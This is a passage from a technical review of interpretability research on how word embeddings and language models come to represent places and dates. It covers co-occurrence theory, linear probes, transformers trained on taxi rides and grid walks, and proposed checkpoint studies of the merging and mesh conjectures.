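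The same reasoning explains how a probe can recover the year from a curved arrangement, such as the bent lines of years that Bhatia and colleagues plotted for a Qwen model. A curve can bend through many dimensions and still advance steadily along one direction.

The faster waves, which carry the map's fine detail, have small values in the word vectors, so the probe needs large weights to use them. Because ridge regression penalizes large weights, the probe recovers the coarse part of the map better than the fine detail.

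### How many components are enough

Karkada and colleagues derive an upper limit for the error of the best linear probe on the r largest components:

error ≤ (6/π²) ÷ ((r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2)

The error is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe misses, or 1 − R² on the items used to fit the probe. D is the number of dimensions, 1 for time and 2 for space. V is 2 for time, the length of the line from −1 to 1, and π for space, the area of a circle of radius 1. The factor 6/π² is about 0.608.

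The last column of the next table gives the error obtained by adding up the contributions of all the missing waves under the same conditions. This column is not from the paper.

| Case | Calculation | Upper limit | Sum of the missing waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, 20 components | 0.608 ÷ (10 − 0.5) | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| Space, 20 components | 0.608 ÷ (2.523 − 0.707) | 0.335 | 0.240 |
| Space, 80 components | 0.608 ÷ (5.046 − 0.707) | 0.140 | 0.110 |

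Twenty components therefore guarantee an R² of at least 0.93 for time but only 0.66 for space. The guarantee is weaker for space because many waves on a map run diagonally and contribute nothing to latitude or longitude. Only four of the 20 slowest components for space help (the first two sine waves in each direction), compared with ten of the 20 for time. Lowering the error limit for space to 0.064 would take about 327 components, since halving the error in two dimensions requires roughly four times as many.

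This is still far fewer than the thousands of entries in a language model's activations. It may explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes worked fairly well with only the largest principal components.

The limit holds under conditions that real data meet only in part. The places or dates must form a large, evenly spaced grid that wraps around at the edges, and the eigenvalues must fall as the waves' frequency increases. The components used must also include both or neither of any two waves of equal strength, such as a sine and its cosine. Real place names cluster in some regions and are missing from the oceans. In a simulated grid with edges, the word vectors reproduced the middle accurately but distorted the borders.

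The limit also concerns how well a probe can fit the data, not how well it predicts unseen items. Karkada and colleagues measured both on Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a probe without a ridge penalty to 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on the rest. As they added components, the error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the unseen years rose sharply once the number of components reached the number of fitted years. At that point, a probe can fit its training data perfectly and still predict other years poorly. A well-chosen ridge penalty removed the spike in error.

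### The circle without the month pairs

The explanation so far suggests that the months form a circle because neighboring months are often mentioned together in texts. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every association between two months to the value expected by chance, which left only zeros in the months' part of the matrix. They then computed a 1,000-entry vector for each word from the altered matrix.

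The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the products between their vectors came close to the associations that the researchers had deleted. The researchers left out "May" when calculating the components because its other meaning, as in "it may rain", distorts its position.

Karkada and colleagues attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects far more words than the twelve months. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In their model of this effect, each word i has a time of year tᵢ at which it is most common, and its probability at time t is

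P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

The function g is highest at zero and falls on both sides. If two words are independent once the time of year is fixed, then averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

K depends only on g and the interval between the two words' times. The symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assumed therefore follows from the hidden variable, and it holds for every seasonal word, not just the names of months.

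The deletion does so little damage because the leading eigenvectors reflect the associations among all the seasonal words, and only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries change. Vectors with only 1,000 dimensions are too short to encode such a small exception, so the overall pattern remains and the missing associations reappear. Much longer vectors could encode the zeros, which would weaken the circle.

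A smaller version of the test confirms that the other words matter. The vectors still put the months in order when the matrix contained only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, with no associations between months. This failed when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. Adding more seasonal words improved the accuracy of the reconstruction faster than adding random words did.

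The effect extends beyond months. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) applies similar mathematics to hidden attributes that are either present or absent, such as male and female. It addresses the older puzzle of why word vectors can still complete "king is to queen as man is to woman" after researchers delete every sentence that contains one of the pairs. Karkada and colleagues also combined these attributes with the seasonal one in a single model and found that the seasonal circle survives in its own set of directions.

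For places, the hidden variable would be location. Words for languages, rivers, plants and dishes vary with location, as do the British spellings and tropical diseases that Barenholtz found among the clues in word vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark's list of world places contains almost 800 million possible pairs, and most probably never occur together in any text. A model could still place two towns that never appear together near each other because both appear with the same regional vocabulary.

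An earlier experiment on maps seems to conflict with this. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones controlled how often place names occurred together. They concluded that traditional word vector models need direct co-occurrence to reproduce a map, though a model that stores individual instances of text did not. Karkada and colleagues ran their deletion test only on months, which are very common words that appear with many seasonal words. Repeating it on cities in the same Wikipedia matrix would show whether regional vocabulary can reproduce a map without direct co-occurrence between city names.

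### Years and states in language models

A language model learns from word order as well as pair counts, and it processes words through many layers. Karkada and colleagues therefore compared the predicted waves with the largest components in trained models. For calendar years, they used their Wikipedia word vectors and the activations of Gemma 2 2B at the end of prompts such as "In the year 1776".

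Both sets of vectors show the predicted open loop for the years 1700 to 2020. In the Wikipedia vectors, plotting one component against another gives the looping curves that sines and cosines of different frequencies produce. The curves have kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they are not interchangeable with other years, which breaks the symmetry locally. Gemma's activations depart from the prediction in a different way. Each digit is a separate token, so the activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar.

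For geography, the researchers assumed that association between any two of the 48 contiguous American states declines exponentially with the distance between their centers. They compared the resulting components with those of the Wikipedia vectors, the text embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and Gemma 2 2B. In all three, the leading components vary slowly across the country, much as predicted. In Gemma 2 2B, this holds only after leaving out the largest component, which separates states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

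This evidence is weaker than the evidence for time. The researchers judged the agreement and chose the two parameters of the decline by eye, although they report that the prediction hardly depends on these parameters. The prompts for the two Gemma-based models also contained the words "The location of the US state".

Slow variation across 48 states doesn't require a smooth map either. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the same theory to concepts arranged in a tree, where association declines with the number of steps between two concepts. If states are associated in text mainly by region, such as New England or the Deep South, the leading components would separate the regions, and on a map of the states they could look much like slow waves. The theory therefore fits both sides of the dispute over maps and groups. Comparing pairs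 of neighboring towns on the same side of a border with pairs on opposite sides could help distinguish a map from groups.

The simplest version of the theory also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the Wikipedia matrix's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues modify the theory to allow negative eigenvalues. They report that their predictions get the frequencies and relative sizes of the components right, but usually not their absolute size.

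Other work suggests that the connection to language models holds beyond a single model. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that Llama 3.1 8B represents weekdays and months as loops when it answers questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. The model's answer probabilities form loops of nearly the same shape. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified theoretical model of next-token training and likewise describes concepts as principal components of statistics in the training data.

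This evidence shows that word statistics and activations match, but it does not yet prove that the statistics cause the activations in a language model. The deletion test is causal, but it involved only word vectors. An equivalent test for language models would be to train them on text with altered co-occurrences and see whether the map changes.

### Recent years are further apart

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) studied the part of GPT-2 small's layer 7 activations that a sparse autoencoder had linked to the years 1900 to 1999. These years form a curve and lie along it in almost perfect order, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99, but recent years are further apart than earlier ones. The distance between two years along the curve therefore depends on more than the interval between them, since otherwise every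 decade would take up the same length.

Distances along the curve have a correlation of 0.99 with differences in time measured on the scale log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. Li and colleagues found a similar compression of the distant past in the similarity ratings of several larger models.

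The theory could accommodate this if the symmetry held on the logarithmic scale. The strength of association between two years would then depend only on the ratio of their distances from the present. A probe could still recover the calendar year, because sums of waves can approximate any smooth function of position, but the error limit above would no longer apply. Karkada and colleagues found that ordinary intervals fit Wikipedia well, so the difference may come from the training text, the period covered or GPT-2's processing before layer 7.

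Modell and colleagues also suggest a different reason for the curvature. A linear formula can recover only the year itself from a straight line, but if the line curves through several dimensions, the formula can also recover other functions of the year, such as its square, which may be useful to later layers. The Wikipedia vectors form similar curves even though no later layer uses them, so the curvature can arise without being useful in this way. Usefulness could still be a reason for a language model to keep or reshape the curves.

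### What the theory explains and what it leaves open

The theory accounts well for how much location information probes can already read at layer 0. The model learns its starting vectors from text too, and the strongest patterns of word co-occurrence are enough for those vectors to encode a coarse map.

It may also explain why Barenholtz's probes failed to date people outside the range of training dates. A sum of waves that follows a straight line over the dates used in the fit need not stay straight outside them. In the earlier example, the first component peaks in 1984, so a probe that was trained only on earlier years and relied on that component would place 2020 in 1948.

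The effect of model size is harder to explain. Longer vectors do not seem to account for it, even though they can hold more components and the error limit falls as the number of components grows. The gap between Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B barely changed when Barenholtz reduced both to 300 components. For the American states, Karkada and colleagues found that short word vectors represented geography more accurately than long ones, presumably because short vectors leave out more of the irregularities. The theory also has no term for the number of layers.

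The theory also does not explain the improvement from layer to layer, because it gives every word a single vector whatever the context. For example, when Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of the months, "May" stayed out of place on the circle in every layer. When they gave it "The month of the year is May", the word started out of place and moved toward its proper position through the layers. They call a theory of this process an open problem.

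The last token of a place name is also often ambiguous on its own. If the later layers only identify which place the name refers to, the slow and fast waves should become easier to decode at about the same depth. If they also add geographic detail, the fast waves should emerge in later layers than the slow ones. Fitting a separate probe to each wave at each layer would distinguish these possibilities.

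## Models trained on known maps and models examined during training

Probing a trained language model shows where in the network a location can be decoded, but not how training produced that representation. To study this, some researchers train small transformers from scratch on data generated from a known map, so they can change the data and observe the effect. Others compare checkpoints of language models to see when features appear during training.

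### A street map learned from taxi rides

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a sequence of tokens giving the starting intersection, the destination, and a turn such as "N" or "SW" for every move, with no coordinates. The best model, trained on random walks, made legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map they reconstructed from its output looked little like Manhattan, and they concluded that the model had not learned the city's layout.

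Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the same model's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. They then fitted a ridge regression to 80% of the intersections and used it to predict the coordinates of the rest. At layer 6 of 48, R² was 0.988 for both latitude and longitude. A model with the same architecture and random weights scored 0.534 and 0.474, so training reduced the unexplained variance by more than 97%.

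Despite this high score, the activations are organized more by which moves are legal than by location. When Beckmann and colleagues clustered the layer 18 averages, the clusters matched the sets of legal moves at each intersection (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) much better than they matched areas of the map (0.19).

The model uses its representations of intersections. In 200 test cases, the researchers subtracted the vector for the taxi's current intersection and added the vector for another one. The model then chose the correct move for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that the model uses the latitude and longitude within those vectors. They also found two directions that encode the bearing of the destination. Removing these directions cut the arrival rate for the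 farthest destinations from 94% to 23%, though over 99% of moves were still legal.

They trace the strange map in the earlier study to interference between the intersection vectors. This occurred mostly when the taxi had driven a long way and was still far from its goal, which almost never happened in the training rides. Reinforcing the correct position after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. A model can therefore hold an accurate map and still give answers that don't fit it. This also weakens the distance test that Davis proposed for language models, because wrong distances wouldn't prove that the map is missing.

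### Why the untrained model doesn't score zero

The untrained network's score of about 0.5 probably comes from the rides themselves and the way attention averages their tokens. A network with random weights still gives each token its own fixed vector, and its attention mixes the vectors of earlier tokens in roughly equal proportions. Midway through a ride, the activation is therefore a scrambled mix of the start, the destination and the moves so far.

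In rides like those used for training, the start and destination are typically nine moves apart, so most rides through an intersection begin and end nearby. Neighboring intersections therefore share many of the same start and destination tokens, which makes their average activations similar, while distant intersections share few. A probe can recover a rough map from this overlap, much as it can from the words that occur near place names.

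*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) used a linear probe on a model of planetary orbits to predict the position each token stood for from the token's starting vector, without averaging over contexts. The probe's R² was about 0 before the model was trained and 0.86 afterward. Random vectors alone contain no map, so the untrained Manhattan model must get its rough map from the rides.

Probes of language models usually use activations from a single occurrence of each name, so an untrained Llama-2 could not benefit from averaging over contexts. It would probably score well above zero anyway, because names that share tokens would have related activations, and spelling alone gives an R² of 0.61 for world places. A fair baseline is therefore the score of an untrained copy of the model given the same names, rather than zero.

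### A map assembled from the prompt

A model trained on Manhattan's streets can store the map in its weights because the streets never change. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, on random walks around 4-by-4 grids. They prevented the model from storing a map in its weights by giving the 16 points new two-letter names in every sequence. In a walk that begins "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", for example, the model has to work out where each point lies from the directions.

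A linear probe for a point's grid coordinates has an R² of 0.15 at layer 1. The score rises through the early layers, levels off around layer 7 and peaks at 0.93 in layer 8. The probe's directions for the two axes are almost perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.04). By layers 11 and 12, the points are grouped instead by the moves they allow. The four points in the middle of the grid, which allow all four moves, form a single cluster despite their different positions.

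Baumgartner and colleagues also tested at which layer the model stops depending on the direction words. They set the activations of all earlier direction words to zero at the input to one layer and asked the model to complete a loop. For loops of four or more moves, accuracy was near zero in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onward. By layer 8, the information required to complete the loop was already present at other positions.

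This curve closely resembles Llama-2's, but the model here can't be retrieving stored locations because the names are new each time. A rise followed by a plateau is therefore weak evidence of factual recall by itself, since several steps of computation on the prompt can produce the same shape. Recall is still the more plausible explanation for Llama-2, because a bare place name gives it no directions to work from. Locations on the grid are also easier to predict, since each axis has only four possible values.

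### What the training task changes

Random walks produce a much better map than efficient routes do. Beckmann and colleagues compared three of the Manhattan models:

| Training rides | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Next intersection predicted correctly by a probe | Error when steering by the bearing directions | Rides without an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 71.7% |
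| Shortest paths with noise | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 74.7% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 91.5% |

The model trained on exact shortest paths is smaller than the random-walk model and had far less data. But the model trained on noisy paths has the same architecture as the random-walk model and processed more tokens, 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion. It went five times through a set of rides about a third as large, so its data were less varied.

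A random walk can continue along any legal street, so predicting it well requires information about all the exits from every intersection. On a shortest path to a destination in the northeast, the next move is usually north or east, so the general direction is enough to predict most moves. That would explain why both shortest-path models can be steered by bearing but identify few intersections.

Baumgartner and colleagues found a similar contrast on their grids. They trained another model to write the shortest path between two points after reading a walk that visited every point once. This model had nearly identical activations for points that mirror each other across the middle of the grid. Fine-tuning it on random walks produced a noisy grid in the early and middle layers, but the model still depended on the direction words in every layer. Besides the walks, the training objective also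 differed, since these models learned only from the path they had to write and not from the walk before it.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) kept the map the same and changed only the task. Transformers with one or two layers predicted random walks that had to end at a fixed point after 20 steps, and some versions added obstacles or a second possible endpoint. Immediately after attention, the activations had almost the same arrangement in every version. A linear probe could read the walker's position from these activations as x/t and y/t, where t is the number of steps taken. The MLP then turned the position into probabilities for the next step, which differed between versions.

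The quantity x/t is the average horizontal step so far, and attention computes such an average whenever it gives all steps equal weight. Even an untrained attention layer weights the steps almost equally, which may raise the untrained Manhattan model's score. Recurrent networks, which process one step at a time and have no attention, predicted the walks equally well but had no separate stage at which position was represented this way. The architecture therefore also affects whether a readable map appears.

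Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained models on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. Park named the cities with random numbers, which gave no clue to their locations, and calculated every answer from their real coordinates, which the models never saw. In six of the seven tasks, a probe for the coordinates eventually reached an R² close to 1.

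The arrangements still looked very different. Cities formed threads in the model trained on distances, a sheet in the one trained on angles, and separate clusters in the one trained on compass directions. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the largest principal components showed a recognizable world map without a probe. Models failed to learn the remaining task, deciding whether two line segments cross, when trained on it alone, but learned it when trained on any of the other tasks as well.

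Location also matters in many kinds of ordinary text, from travel directions to descriptions of climate, and this variety may help language models form a map. But a map is much more useful for answering Park's questions than for predicting most text, so these experiments show what training can produce under favorable conditions.

Park also fine-tuned the seven-task model on data about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. A probe fitted to the original cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when this data included distance questions as when it did not. The problem did not arise when cities in the same part of the ocean were in the training data from the start. Whether a model with a good map adds new places to it depends heavily on the task through which it learns about them.

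### The merging and mesh conjectures

Gurnee and Tegmark end their paper with two conjectures about how language models might build their maps. The first is that a model begins with separate features such as "is in Norway" and "is in Italy", and that training later organizes them into a geometry. They suggest that training checkpoints could show whether this happens at a particular point or gradually.

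The other conjecture is the mesh of reference points mentioned in earlier sections. The model would represent a place as a weighted sum of the directions for the nearest points at each level of detail:

location part of the activation ≈ Σ over levels Σ over nearby points (weight × direction of the point)

Suppose one level has points at latitudes 40° and 50°, and a town has weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on them. A probe that assigns each point its latitude estimates the town's latitude as 0.3 × 40° + 0.7 × 50° = 47°. With separate country features, the weights can only be 0 or 1, so the estimate would be either 40° or 50°. Gurnee and Tegmark expect larger models to have more accurate weights as well as a finer mesh.

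Park's model of angles comes closest to showing a merger. Nearby cities gathered into clusters during a long period when the loss barely improved, and a map of the world formed as the loss began to fall. The map stayed almost fixed after the first 15% of training, although accuracy kept improving. But the model had no country names from which to form features like "is in Norway", and all its training questions required geometry.

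Beckmann and colleagues measured a smaller Manhattan model at 12 checkpoints, four of which appear here.

| Training step | Intersections with all legal moves correct | Error in the bearing of the destination | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 39% | 32.9° | 4% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 20.5° | 22% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 19.4° | 71% |
| 300,000 | 99% | 18.3° | 99.6% |

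This model first grouped intersections by their legal moves and later learned to tell the intersections in each group apart. It also became good at telling direction before it could reliably identify most intersections. That order doesn't fit the simple idea that a model learns individual places and then arranges them. However, the checkpoint measurements did not include latitude and longitude, and models trained on ordinary text may learn in a different order because legal moves matter far less in text than in taxi routes.

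### How often a fact has to appear

The facts behind such a map may become linearly readable at different times because some appear in text much more often than others. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* tracked 25 types of fact across eight checkpoints for each of two OLMo models, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. One type was the country a landmark is in, which is similar to the "is in place X" information in the merging conjecture.

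For each type, the researchers used eight examples to estimate a formula of the form

o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the activation for the subject, such as a landmark, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the answer. They then used the formula to edit one subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer. They counted the representation as nearly perfectly linear if this worked more than 90% of the time.

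Formulas passed this test when the subject and answer appeared together more often than a threshold frequency. That threshold averaged about 1,000 appearances together for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Across the types of fact, how often the subject and answer appeared together correlated with success on the test (correlation 0.82).

If mentions are spread evenly, a pair that appears together 1,000 times in 2 trillion tokens has done so only about 20 times by the 41-billion-token checkpoint. A pair would need about 49,000 shared appearances over the whole of training to reach 1,000 by then. The locations of countries and capitals might therefore become linearly readable early, and those of small towns much later or never. The larger OLMo model needs only a quarter as many shared appearances as the smaller one, so it could learn the locations of towns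 that the smaller model misses in the same text. The map would then seem to gain finer detail with model size.

That is an extrapolation from other facts. The thresholds apply to the average for a type of fact, not to individual pairs. Three models are also too few to establish an effect of size. Models can also recall facts without a good linear formula. For example, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although stars and constellations appeared together about 21 times on average and the edits worked 44% of the time.

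### What language-model checkpoints show so far

No published study appears to have probed places or dates across a language model's training checkpoints, so neither conjecture has been tested directly. Gurnee and Tegmark probed only finished Pythia models, as did Godey and colleagues, although the intermediate checkpoints are public.

The closest evidence about time comes from a study of months. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) report in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* that the geometric arrangement of months and numbers forms early in the training of OLMo-2-7B, long before the model can answer questions such as which month comes three months after March. This timing makes sense if the arrangement comes from word statistics and the model only later learns to compute with it.

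Hong and colleagues also tested whether imposing an arrangement on a model's activations helps it learn. They added a training penalty that pulled the activations for numbers toward a helix, a shape earlier work had found in trained models. In a model with 53 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on new addition problems from 18% to 70%. Assigning the numbers to the wrong points on the same helix reduced accuracy, so the correct arrangement matters, not just the extra penalty. They also tried target shapes for 36 kinds of concept, including spheres for places. Among the shapes that did not already encode the answers, only those for numbers and months gave robust gains. There is no comparable evidence yet that training a model to arrange places on a sphere helps it learn geography.

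Pythia's representations in general seem to settle locally before they settle globally. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that each activation's nearest neighbors become stable after about 4% of training, while measures of the overall shape take until about 25%. These overall measures describe how evenly the activations spread across directions. They don't measure whether the representations preserve geographic positions, such as Norway being north of Italy. The result therefore doesn't show that the model groups nearby places before arranging the groups as on a map, although that process might produce the same pattern.

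The number of directions in use also rises and then falls during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes three phases in the geometry of OLMo-2 and Pythia. Such changes could affect a probe's score even if the model's information about places stayed the same. A checkpoint study would need to account for this, for instance by fitting every probe to the same number of principal components.

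Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use a crosscoder to follow individual features across training checkpoints. The crosscoder learns one list of features shared by several checkpoints, with separate weights for reading each feature from, and writing it back to, each checkpoint's activations. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would produce separate lists of features with no simple way to match them. If a feature's output weights in the crosscoder are large for the last checkpoint and near zero for the first, the feature emerged between the two.

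Researchers applied crosscoders to the middle layer of three one-billion-parameter models to study how they learn to match verbs to their subjects. In Pythia, the features that mattered after 1 billion tokens of training often responded to word fragments such as "-ists". After 4 billion tokens, the features that mattered included one for plural nouns that refer to people. A feature for multi-word names, including place names, mattered mainly at the end of training. This hints that models may learn to treat long place names as units fairly late. However, the researchers selected features for their effect on grammar, so the same feature could have served other purposes earlier.

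### How to test the conjectures

A direct test could use Gurnee and Tegmark's list of world places and the public Pythia checkpoints, starting with the untrained model. At each checkpoint and layer, researchers would fit a new probe to predict a place's coordinates and measure how well another probe identifies its country. They would also test the coordinate probe on whole countries left out of its training data, and compare the average activations of neighboring and distant countries.

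The results should distinguish the merging conjecture from the co-occurrence theory. In that theory, word vectors learn the broadest patterns first, so a language model that learned in the same order would have a rough layout of the world before it could separate most countries.

| Measurement | If separate country features merge | If the broad layout comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying a place's country | high before the map forms | still low when a rough map appears |
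| Proximity error for held-out countries | near 0.5 at first, falling later | falls from the start |
| Similarity between neighboring countries | no higher than for distant ones at first | higher from the start |

Shared regional features could produce the pattern in the last column without a continuous map, as they could for the held-out countries in finished models. The researchers would therefore also need to check whether the order of towns within a country improves and whether towns just across a border from each other become similar. Following each place separately over several training runs would show whether changes are sudden and whether they happen at similar points in each run.

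To test for the mesh, researchers could train crosscoders on activations for place names in several Pythia sizes and check whether the larger models have more features for small areas. A town halfway between two reference points should activate the features for both points about equally, and shifting that balance toward one point should change the model's answers about which places are nearby.
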